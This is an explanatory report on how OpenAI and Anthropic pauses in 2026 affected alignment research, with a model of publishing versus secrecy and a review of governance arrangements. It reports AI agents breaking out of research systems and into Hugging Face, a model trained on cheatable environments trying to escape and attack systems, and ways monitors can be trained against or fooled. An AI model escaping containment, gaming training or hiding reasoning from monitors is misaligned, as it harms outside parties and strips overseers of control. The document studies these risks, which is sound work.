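OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to give independent evaluators the same access as employees. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell well short of that promise. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, can speak only to certain staff, and will not check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers also saw the agreements as a retreat. OpenAI had recently fired them, reportedly for sharing information improperly while working with an outside safety group, and Mowshowitz thought the firings might make other employees more reluctant to help assessors.

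Secrecy also limits what other researchers will learn from the assessments. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions weaken its conclusions, but readers will not be able to check the missing evidence.

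There is less evidence on access to raw chains of thought. Apollo's work includes testing whether the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards would be detectable. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside organisations that test its models' hacking abilities to monitor each model's thinking while it works, so these testers presumably see it in some form. Neither arrangement helps a university group that wants to study the same models.

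Outsiders still have much less access than employees, and a few well-connected groups have much more than other outsiders. Nobody knows how many interpretability or oversight experiments closed models have prevented.

### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI shut down the service where models in training ran code, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research systems and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also stopped running frontier models in research clusters when they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then decided case by case which training runs and experiments could resume.

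OpenAI did no reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. Smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing as of 18 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that OpenAI had shifted resources towards safety. The restrictions therefore gave some safety researchers more resources while interrupting the work of others.

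On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model it was developing, might be capable of severe cyberattacks, and from then on allowed it to run only in more secure systems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, in the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning fell by 59.2 per cent for Astra-class models and rose by 17.2 per cent for other models. The increase offset about 85 per cent of the fall.

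These percentages imply that if computing totalled 100 units before 7 August, Astra-class models accounted for about 25.5 and other models for about 74.5. A week later the figures were about 10.4 and 87.3, so the total had fallen by only about 2 per cent. OpenAI thought researchers had moved some of their training and experiments to models still available, and staff reported doing so.

The figures are good evidence that the restriction reduced work on Astra. They are weaker evidence that it caused the increase elsewhere, because they cover only one week and some of the other projects might have grown anyway. OpenAI compiled the figures and used them to argue that companies will redirect computing to other uses when new controls restrict it.

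The figures also combine alignment research with other work. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the computing for Astra-class experiments went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. If just over half of Astra's 25.5 units went to such tests immediately before 7 August, they used about 12.8 units. Only 10.4 units remained a week later, so at least 2.4 units of testing, or almost a fifth, must have ended or moved to other models. The reduction would be that small only if OpenAI had stopped all other work on Astra. All the tests could also have stopped, because the total fell by 15.1 units, more than the tests had used.

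Even this range does not measure lost alignment research. Some tests may simply have finished. Checking whether a model can escape a secure environment is also different from studying why it would try, and these figures leave out the many alignment experiments that do not involve reinforcement learning.

OpenAI moved safety and alignment work to the more secure systems first, which makes a loss near the lower end of the range more likely. But safety and alignment researchers still had to wait until the new systems were ready. On 18 August, OpenAI had yet to move a significant number of training runs and evaluations on Astra, and it did not say how many of them were for safety.

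The new monitoring uses extra computing whenever the model runs. Classifiers inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it generates, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing. OpenAI estimated that this added about 20 per cent to the inference computing being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights. A team with a fixed amount of inference computing could therefore do only about 83 per cent as much work under monitoring.

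The monitoring requirement covers reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. Alignment experiments of that kind also need the extra computing, which comes out of the team's budget unless the company increases it. But the monitoring is itself safety work, so some of this computing moves from one safety purpose to another. OpenAI also said that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but did not say how much of that research concerned alignment.

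Another restriction that summer led directly to new alignment work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that behaved in unwanted ways during employee use. The company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's alignment and added monitoring, then restored limited access. Existing tests had missed these failures, so the pause was useful partly because staff had already been using a capable model. This supports letting safety researchers work with such models, but also stopping when they find something wrong.

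### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's pauses affected safety testing more directly. According to a letter from the office of US Representative Greg Casar, Anthropic began reviewing records of its evaluations on 23 July. After the review showed that its models had accessed outside computer systems without permission, the company halted external cyber evaluations of unreleased models and briefly halted internal ones.

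Both kinds of evaluation had resumed by 31 August. If the external halt began no earlier than the review, it lasted less than six weeks. During that time Anthropic had less independent evidence about what its unreleased models could do. Anthropic did not report how many evaluations it had postponed, so the length of the halt is the only measure of how much it set back testing. But flaws in these evaluations had let models harm outsiders, and continuing them unchanged would have produced more evidence at the risk of more break-ins.

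ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* describes new rules for the outside testers, who must check that a model cannot leave its test environment, confirm that each task has a solution, and watch every run as it happens. Small testing groups may find this hard to afford. When the pathogen rules changed, some biologists similarly had to spend research money on security.

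For several weeks, Anthropic also stopped using its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated tasks for training a model. It used the time to build a classifier that detects escape attempts, and adjusted the classifier so that training would not reward the model for evading it. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were waiting for human review or an improved classifier.

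An earlier pause had protected another monitor. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month after discovering, among other problems, that some runs had accidentally trained on a model's chain of thought. Staff found faults in more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and repaired them before reusing them. The pause delayed new environments, including those for alignment research, but it also made the company's remaining evidence about its models more reliable.

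Anthropic's pauses do not seem to have stopped all its alignment experiments that summer. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that it could cheat on, then tested it in simulations based partly on the recent incidents. The model tried to escape its simulated test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This result suggests why repairing the environments was worth some delay.

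Starting in April, Anthropic also assigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers left their usual work on training to help with safeguards and security. The security effort took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. That may have delayed some alignment projects, but Anthropic did not say which ones.

### The September pause and what resumed

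OpenAI's September pause was shorter but broader. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links it to an incident on 20 September. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, the company stopped training, evaluating and internally using its most capable models. Alignment researchers who needed these models would have had to stop as well, unless they had an exemption.

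At least one kind of safety work continued during OpenAI's 11-day pause in frontier model training. The company had AI agents try to break out of its restricted environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the problems and resumed reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October, but barred internet access during frontier training.

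Alignment researchers could have lost at most roughly 3 per cent of a year's working time to the eleven-day pause itself, even if all of them depended on these models and could do no other work. Some experiments may have taken longer to restart, and others may no longer be possible without internet access. The estimate also leaves out anything researchers would have discovered in time to improve a model before its release.

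Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had stopped AI development altogether by December. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the models GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional use on 17 November, and that Anthropic had temporarily suspended some tests that gave models internet access.

Anthropic then delayed its next flagship model for a different reason. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay did not result from an incident. Dozens of engineers had already moved from capabilities work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research projects continued.

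| Restriction in 2026 | Latest reported state |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Resumed after two weeks |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Restarted on 28 August |
| OpenAI: smaller experimental training runs | Some still on hold on 1 September |
| Anthropic: cyber evaluations of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August under new rules |
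| Anthropic: riskier reinforcement learning environments | Most training resumed by 31 August; some environments still on hold |
| OpenAI: training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Training and internal use resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic: pretraining of its next flagship model | Postponed until January 2027 at the earliest |

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date of the largest run but does not explain what the smaller runs still on hold were for. Holding them back did little harm to alignment research if they were meant to make models more capable. But if they were alignment experiments, the company had restarted its largest training run before the research that might have made it safer.

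The January delay differs from the summer pauses because it holds back a more capable model while adding people to safety work. Alignment researchers will have more colleagues and more time with existing models, but will wait at least six weeks longer for the next one. Most of the newcomers will need time to learn the work, so the number who moved is a poor measure of how much safety research they will do.

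In their August and September posts, the companies did not report how many alignment experiments the pauses delayed, how long researchers waited, or what they did in the meantime. Outsiders could not work this out by comparing Astra with other models, because researchers moved work between them. A better measure would be a list of every paused experiment, with its purpose, the length of the delay and whether researchers completed it on another model. OpenAI could probably compile one, since it already records computing use by type of model and knows that most of Astra's in late July went to testing safeguards.

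## How to weigh a restriction's benefits against its costs

Weighing a pause requires knowing how much it delays dangerous systems as well as which experiments it delays. Hobbhahn and Chan weighed both sides for interpretability papers in 2023, and thought there was no general answer about whether to publish, because it depends on how much a finding helps alignment compared with capabilities.

### Judging a single finding

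Hobbhahn and Chan offered rough guidance. Findings about how neural networks work in general are the riskiest, since they can lead to new designs or training methods. Detection methods such as probes seem safer, and another example of a known mechanism carries very little risk. Researchers should also ask how many people need to see a finding. Most of the direct benefit to alignment comes from a small community working on similar problems, while a larger audience mainly helps the field recruit and the researcher build a career.

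Others doubted anyone could sort findings this way. One participant in the discussion thought alignment and capabilities depend on the same understanding of networks, and that people would learn only years after publication which one a finding had helped more. Nanda thought indirect effects were too hard to track and preferred to ask whether a result would directly help a capability researcher without improving anyone's understanding of models.

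Weighing a restriction's benefits against its costs applies the idea of differential technological development. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes this as slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up those that improve safety, and traces the term to a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* explains that the order in which technologies arrive matters even if all of them arrive eventually. If vaccines had come before long sea voyages, they could have prevented huge epidemics in the Americas.

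Sandbrink et al (2024), in *Risk-sensitive innovation*, point out that the approach works only if people can foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, and conclude that both are sometimes possible. Past bans suggest that changing the timing is hard. Sandberg found that they tended to fail when a technology was cheap, easy to copy and in demand, and that none was completely effective. He also thinks bans affect research more than the technologies themselves, because researchers usually work openly and depend on funding and reputation. If so, a restriction could slow alignment researchers considerably while doing much less to stop people who want the capabilities.

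### A simple model

Suppose a team has made a finding and can publish it, share it with a trusted circle, or tell nobody. Telling nobody is the baseline, with a value of zero. Publishing saves *s* months of alignment work but brings dangerous capabilities forward by *d* months, so safety methods gain *s* − *d* months on dangerous systems, and publishing helps when *s* is greater than *d*.

A trusted circle keeps a fraction *f* of the benefit to alignment and leaks a fraction *g* of the spillover, which changes the margin by *fs* − *gd*. (Here *f* and *g* are shares of one finding's effects, not the speeds of research during a halt.) The circle is better than publication when

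*d* > *s*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *g*).

If *s* is 3 months, *f* is 0.6 and *g* is 0.1, the circle is better than publication when *d* is more than about 1.33 months. The table gives the change in the margin in months. Its numbers and the ones above are only illustrative.

| Spillover from publishing (*d*) | Publish | Trusted circle | Tell nobody | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +2.5 | +1.75 | 0 | Publish |
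| 1 | +2 | +1.7 | 0 | Publish |
| 2 | +1 | +1.6 | 0 | Trusted circle |
| 3 | 0 | +1.5 | 0 | Trusted circle |
| 6 | −3 | +1.2 | 0 | Trusted circle |
| 20 | −17 | −0.2 | 0 | Tell nobody |

Total secrecy beats publication only when *d* is more than 3 months, and even then the circle is better than both until *d* reaches 18 months. Telling nobody is therefore the best choice only if the spillover is very large or the circle leaks much more of it. If the circle leaked half the spillover instead of a tenth, it would be the best choice only when *d* was between 2.4 and 3.6 months. A circle that leaks the same share of the spillover as it keeps of the benefit is never the best choice, because its result always falls between those of publication and total secrecy.

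If *d* rose in proportion to *s*, as Hobbhahn and Chan suspect, the best choice would be the same for minor and major findings. With these values of *f* and *g*, the circle would be better than publication whenever *d* exceeded 44 per cent of *s*.

One researcher they consulted thought that if work is too risky to publish, it is often better not to do it. In the model, a finding that the team should share with nobody is worth only what the team can do with it alone. A small group without access to frontier models might be able to do very little with it.

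### What counts as a month saved

It is easy to overestimate *s* because it measures how much sooner safety methods will be ready, not how much work a finding saves. In a hypothetical example from one argument against publishing, aligning AGI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 are five-year projects that can run in parallel, and the other 100 are four 25-year problems that extra people cannot speed up.

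If AGI is 26 years away, researchers can finish the four long problems, which take 25 years. If publishing a finding immediately completed all 900 person-years of divisible work but brought AGI forward by two years, researchers would have only 24 years and could not finish the long problems in time. In the model, this finding has an *s* of zero and a *d* of 24 months. A finding that reduced the time needed for the long problems could have a large *s* even if it saved few hours of work.

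Nobody knows how much of alignment research has to happen in sequence. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that progress depends on the means of dividing and coordinating work as well as on the amount of effort. Its example is teams of AI agents, which let a project use more computing power at once. Such teams might let alignment researchers do some work in parallel that now seems sequential, though capability researchers could use them too.

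A reader of *A note about differential technological development* thought the arrival date mattered less than how long people would have between understanding the basic route to AGI and facing a strong superintelligence. The reader guessed that each doubling of this period could be worth 0.5 to 1 per cent of the future, and thought that keeping working systems close to the limit of what was technically possible might lengthen it. On this view, some capability progress could be useful, and it would be wrong to count every month of *d* as a loss, as the model does.

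### Rare spillovers and rediscovery

A small chance of a very large spillover can change the best choice. Suppose a finding would normally bring dangerous capabilities forward by 1.2 months, so that publishing is slightly better than using the circle. If there is also a 2 per cent chance that it brings them forward by a further 12 months, the expected value of *d* rises by 0.24 months to 1.44, and the circle becomes the better choice. A similarly small chance of a large benefit to alignment can offset this. A 2 per cent chance of saving 12 more months of alignment work would add 0.24 months to *s*, cancelling the effect on the choice between publishing and telling nobody.

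Averages can still mislead, because a 12-month loss may be much more than 12 times as bad as a one-month loss. Suppose safety methods would otherwise be ready six months before a dangerous system. Gaining or losing a month would make little difference, but a 12-month spillover would leave the methods three months late, even after counting the three months that publication saved. If the methods would otherwise be a year late, a small chance of saving 18 months could be worth more than a guarantee of saving one month.

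Secrecy also matters less if someone else will soon make the same discovery. Suppose a finding makes alignment research 25 per cent faster and capability research 5 per cent faster, and another group will publish it in 12 months. Publishing now gives an *s* of 3 months and a *d* of 0.6 months. If the other group will publish in 4 months, *s* is 1 month and *d* is 0.2 months. Both fall by two-thirds, so the best choice stays the same but makes less difference.

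The prospect of private rediscovery is a reason to publish. If the leading capability team finds the same method after 4 months and tells nobody, secrecy delays that team by only 0.2 months, while alignment researchers still lose 3 months.

Researchers can sometimes guess that others are close behind. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) recounts that he at first vowed to tell nobody, but correctly assumed that other scientists were doing similar experiments. In other cases, an idea takes a long time to be realised. Sandberg notes that Charles Babbage planned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but engineers did not finish building most of it until 1991.

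Publishing a finding late may also not make up for everything lost by keeping it secret. The US government can issue secrecy orders that keep inventions out of the public domain. According to Sandberg, these orders reduced later inventions based on the secret ones, even after the government lifted the orders.

### When research damages a monitor

The model's two quantities don't include damage to monitors. If a developer trains against a published monitor, dangerous systems may not arrive any sooner, but people become less able to recognise them.

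Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the next frontier model is deceptive, and a held-out monitor would catch 80 per cent of deceptive models before release. The chance of releasing a deceptive model is then 2 per cent. If the developer trains against the monitor and makes it useless, the chance rises to 10 per cent. If publishing the monitor creates a 25 per cent chance that the developer does this, publication raises the overall risk from 2 to 4 per cent.

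To compare this with *s* and *d*, someone has to decide how much each extra month of margin reduces the risk. Suppose it removes half a percentage point. If *s* is 3 months and *d* is 1, publishing adds 2 months to the margin, which removes 1 point of risk, but the damaged monitor adds 2 points. Sharing the monitor in the trusted circle adds 1.7 months, which removes 0.85 points. If sharing it there is a tenth as likely to lead to training against the monitor, the added risk is 0.2 points. The circle is therefore better, although publishing would have been better if the monitor had not been at risk.

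Publication could also improve the monitor. If readers' criticism raised the share of deceptive models it caught from 80 to 90 per cent, the risk would fall by 1 percentage point, provided nobody trained against it. The decision to publish therefore depends partly on how easily researchers could build a working replacement if a developer did train against the monitor.

### The most optimistic judge

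So far the model has had one decision-maker, but several people may know about a finding, and any of them can publish it. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when everyone wants what is best for the world and their errors are unbiased.

In the model Bostrom and colleagues use, each of *N* people estimates an action's true value with an independent random error. If the action is harmful and each person has a probability *p* of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and publishing a finding does harm equal to one standard deviation of the error. Then *p* is about 16 per cent, and the chance that at least one person publishes is about 50 per cent with four people and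 82 per cent with ten.

Nuclear secrecy is an example. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and all had chosen to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought this secrecy prevented proper public scrutiny of nuclear policy, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

Similarly, when any one person can block an action, a good action is more likely to be blocked as more people hold vetoes. If publishing would do as much good as it did harm in the previous example, each person has a 16 per cent chance of wrongly opposing it. Two people with vetoes would wrongly block it 29 per cent of the time, and four about half the time. The American and Chinese vetoes in MIRI's draft treaty could lead to such errors. They could also be used out of self-interest, which the model does not include.

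The curse also affects how large a trusted circle should be. If each member has an independent 1 per cent chance of publishing a finding, the chance of a leak is about 10 per cent with ten members and 33 per cent with forty. More members can also find more errors and do more with the finding, so *f* rises along with *g*. If *s* is 3 months and *d* is 2, expanding the circle from ten members to forty is worthwhile only if *f* rises from 0.6 to more than about 0.75.

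Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. People can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts, although sharing the information may be what is in dispute. They can also require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. If true values vary around zero as much as people's errors in estimating them do, each of two people should act only when they estimate a benefit of at least 0.54 standard deviations, and each of four should require a full standard deviation. If a standard deviation were one month, each of four researchers should publish only if they thought *s* exceeded *d* by at least a month.

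People can also follow a majority vote or, if they cannot hold one, try to predict its result. If five people assessed the harmful finding described above, a majority would wrongly favour publication about 3 per cent of the time, compared with a 58 per cent chance of publication if any one of them could decide to publish alone.

These figures assume that people make errors independently. When people share assumptions, one unusually optimistic person is less likely to publish against everyone else's judgement, but a majority vote is also less reliable.

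*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises Bostrom and colleagues' concession that history does not clearly show that more conformity would have been beneficial. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than its failures, and that people in the past may have been too deferential for other reasons, so the curse may have partly corrected this deference.

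The unilateralist's curse also does not affect everyone who acts alone. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that it is a mistake to see the curse as a flaw of agents in general, and a reader observes that people who know they are fallible act more cautiously. Researchers who already hold back because they know about the curse would correct for it twice if they also gave every colleague a veto, and they might withhold many findings that would have done more good than harm.

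### Cooperation between rival countries

Governments face a similar choice when they consider sharing safety research with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations. Both countries benefited from a lower risk of accidents, and the devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive information about weapons.

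Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, rated the risks of cooperation in four areas. They asked whether cooperation would advance capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up or pull ahead, expose other sensitive information, or give someone an opportunity to cause harm.

| Area | Advances capabilities worldwide | Helps a rival's capabilities | Exposes sensitive information | Creates opportunities for harm |
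|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI systems or data centres | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Protocols: agreeing on standards and good practice | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Infrastructure: sharing software or computing power for research | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Evaluations: testing what systems can do and how safe they are | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |

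Bucknall and colleagues concluded that countries could cooperate more easily on verification and protocols, but did not advise them to avoid the other two areas. Protocols mostly record what all sides already know. Verification checks claims already made about a system, although inspectors might learn about a data centre's security, or a rival might secretly add a way to fake compliance. Shared computing power is riskier because people can use it for many purposes.

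Evaluations can spread methods for getting the most out of a model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" significantly improved their performance on many tasks. Tests of biological or cyber capabilities may also require sensitive expert knowledge.

The ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they do not cover scalable oversight, interpretability or adversarial training. Bucknall and colleagues also did not assess the benefits of cooperation in each area. They estimated something like the model's *d* but not its *s*, so the ratings cannot show where cooperation would do the most good. Protocols have the lowest risks but might contribute little new knowledge.

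The ratings account for who gains, which the model leaves out. A government may oppose sharing a finding that helps alignment more than capabilities if its rival would get most of the capability benefit. Someone concerned only with the worldwide margin between alignment and capabilities would still favour sharing it, unless helping the rival made both countries race faster.

### The inputs people disagree about most

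People who worry about spillover expect *d* to grow as interpretability improves. Past estimates would not justify total secrecy in the worked example. The highest figure implied by the debate about ChatGPT's effect on AGI is ten weeks, or about 2.3 months, and even that would favour a trusted circle. But that figure is for a whole product rather than one finding, and there is no agreed estimate of how much time the underlying research saved alignment researchers.

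Opponents of secrecy expect *f* to be low and rediscovery to come soon. The losses measured in American stem cell research can't be used to estimate *f*, because they followed a funding limit rather than secrecy.

People who oppose training on monitors care most about whether a held-out monitor would keep working and whether researchers could replace it. They would want to restrict the use of a finding that could ruin the last reliable monitor, even if the finding had a large *s* and almost no *d*.

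Supporters of a treaty think safety methods may be decades away while dangerous systems are much closer. On that view, saving three months of alignment work makes little difference, and halting capability research matters far more than choosing which alignment papers to publish. Someone who expects smooth progress and fairly easy alignment would value those three months more.

In the model, every month of faster alignment is a benefit. People worried about misuse would value some of those months less, or consider them harmful, depending on who controls the most capable systems.

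Researchers could narrow some of these disagreements with experiments. They could share comparable findings with groups of different sizes, then record how many errors each group found and how quickly its members built on the work. This would give a rough estimate of *f*, but not of *d*.

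## Who decides, and under what rules

Someone has to estimate how much a finding or experiment would help alignment and how much harm it might do, then decide whether to restrict it. People in different positions know different things and have different interests, so they tend to make different mistakes.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What they can see | Likely error | How to correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
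| Researcher's own judgement | Anyone who knows the finding | The finding, but little of what other groups know | Publishing too readily if many people know it; holding back too much if the researcher is new or anxious | Publish a withheld finding later; nobody can take back a published one |
| Review by an employer | Managers or a committee | The finding and the company's other unpublished work | Withholding whatever would help competitors | Managers reconsider, though outsiders rarely know there is anything to challenge |
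| Structured access | The developer | The outsider's plans and use of the model | Refusing work that could embarrass the company | Ask again, or appeal to an outside body if there is one |
| Review by a funder or public board | Officials and outside experts | Whatever applicants submit | Drawing a rule too broadly or deciding too slowly | Submit new evidence or a revised plan |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer sets the limits; the evaluators draw the conclusions | Internal models and records within those limits | Missing problems outside the agreed scope | Disclose the limits and ask for more access |

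### Researchers and their employers

A researcher deciding alone can act quickly but may not know that a capability team already uses the same method. If the researcher wrongly withholds a finding, nobody else knows there is a mistake to correct.

Conjecture, an alignment company in London, tried to replace private judgements about what to share with a written rule. Its 2022 policy on infohazards (information that could do harm by spreading) sorted information into three levels. Staff could share public information with anyone, private information within particular groups, and secrets only with named individuals. Such a rule prevents some accidental leaks because people know whom they can talk to. But someone still has to judge how dangerous each finding is, and a company's own staff may share the same blind spots.

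The default also matters. Suppose reviewers can't decide whether to publish 40 of 100 findings. A company that publishes by default will release those 40, while one that follows MIRI's 2018 policy will keep them private.

Employers also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish. The reported aim was to stay competitive, not to improve safety. But whatever the motive, delaying a safety paper also delays outside criticism of it, and a manager who wants to keep a method from a rival may be tempted to call it dangerous.

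The large companies also have bodies that decide whether a model is too risky. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison of company policies, lists OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, and Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust. Judging models may not prepare these bodies to decide whether to publish a new probe, because that decision also depends on what other researchers would do with it.

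### Outside researchers, funders and public boards

Structured access lets outsiders study a model, but the developer chooses who gets access and what they may do. Even researchers who use only a public chatbot may break the company's terms of use, which may forbid the attempts to produce harmful answers that a safety test requires. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for this work. Companies would promise not to sue researchers or suspend their accounts if they tested models in good faith and disclosed flaws responsibly. Universities or non-profit organisations could help decide who qualified, and researchers could appeal against a suspension.

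Later that year, the US Copyright Office recommended against a related exemption from the law on bypassing digital locks. It thought the main obstacle was the companies' control over their own services, which a copyright exemption would not change. Researchers therefore still needed the companies' cooperation.

A safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue researchers, would help adversarial testing most, because researchers can look for jailbreaks through ordinary accounts. It would help interpretability research less, because it would not give researchers access to a model's activations.

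Funders can intervene before a project starts. Guest and colleagues recommended that they consult outside experts, have someone argue against a proposed project, and ask how much the work would reduce the risk of accidents and misuse, how much it might increase those risks, and whether anything could prevent the increase. A funder has less commercial interest in the answers than an employer does, but it has to judge a proposal before anyone knows the results. Guest and colleagues also suggested that national AI safety institutes could pass sensitive findings between groups working to reduce risk.

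In December 2011, after reviewing two finished papers on bird flu in ferrets, a public board that advises the US government on biosecurity recommended leaving out key details. In March 2012, after seeing revised papers and more evidence, the board unanimously supported full publication of one paper and voted 12 to 6 in favour of the other. It could change its mind because the details were still unpublished and the researchers could answer its concerns. The reversal took about three months, which could be a long time in AI.

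A similar board for AI would need to know what companies do with unreleased models. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) reported in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the American and British institutes assessed models only before public release and had no mechanism for assessing those used inside a company. They suggested that governments evaluate internal models continuously and interview technical staff. Without such measures, a board would have to rely on the developer's account of why an experiment was dangerous or harmless.

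### Safety cases

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power use similar arguments. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because new capabilities bring behaviour that is hard to predict.

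Several senior leaders would review each case, and any of them could stop the run. The Chinese news report *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, from IT之家, lists the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist among the reviewers. OpenAI also wanted the leaders responsible for training to answer for the safety case in their performance reviews.

Most alignment experiments would not need a safety case, because they use smaller models or involve no reinforcement learning. But a team trying a new oversight method in a frontier run would need one. If any one of three leaders can block a run, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a sound experiment, it will be blocked about 14 per cent of the time. If each has a 60 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous run, all three will miss it only about 6 per cent of the time. Those odds may be acceptable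 for a huge training run, but less so for a small alignment experiment that staff could easily contain. Real leaders would share information and deadlines, so several of them could make the same mistake.

Safety cases could benefit alignment researchers by increasing demand for their work. A developer that has to show its monitors function needs people who can test them. But the developer may mainly want evidence that lets the next run proceed.

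According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI has a guideline that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, so that training does not teach the model to hide its reasoning from monitors. Applied strictly, this guideline would have ruled out OpenAI's own 2025 experiment on penalising "bad thoughts" in a frontier reasoning model, which is some of the best evidence for the rule. Researchers could still run such experiments on small models, but they would need an exemption to test whether more capable models respond differently.

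The guidelines allow some protective research. They recommend using versions of a model saved during frontier training to attack the company's own safeguards, if someone has first analysed whether this is safe. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's later rules are broader. *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage of development or use. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them.

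OpenAI has also made it easier to stop an experiment that it should not have approved. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* describes a "Control Room" that can, within 35 seconds of an order, stop a model in a research project from producing further output. If staff can stop an experiment that quickly, they have less reason to forbid it in advance, although 35 seconds may be too long if the model has already found a way to escape.

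### Embedded evaluators

Outside testers used to see a model mostly in its final form, shortly before release. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argued that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks may also appear while a company uses a model internally, and these risks depend on the company's monitors and procedures as well as on the model.

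In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar to what employees have. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started doing this with METR. The arrangement is more formal than METR's earlier work with AI companies, which *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes as informal pilots.

According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. The METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture, which could limit any study of how a model works internally. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without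 revealing the redacted content.

Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom than METR. The company is developing three tiers of access, with METR in the top one. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without permission, subject to redactions. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, started in the lowest tier, where it reviewed the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

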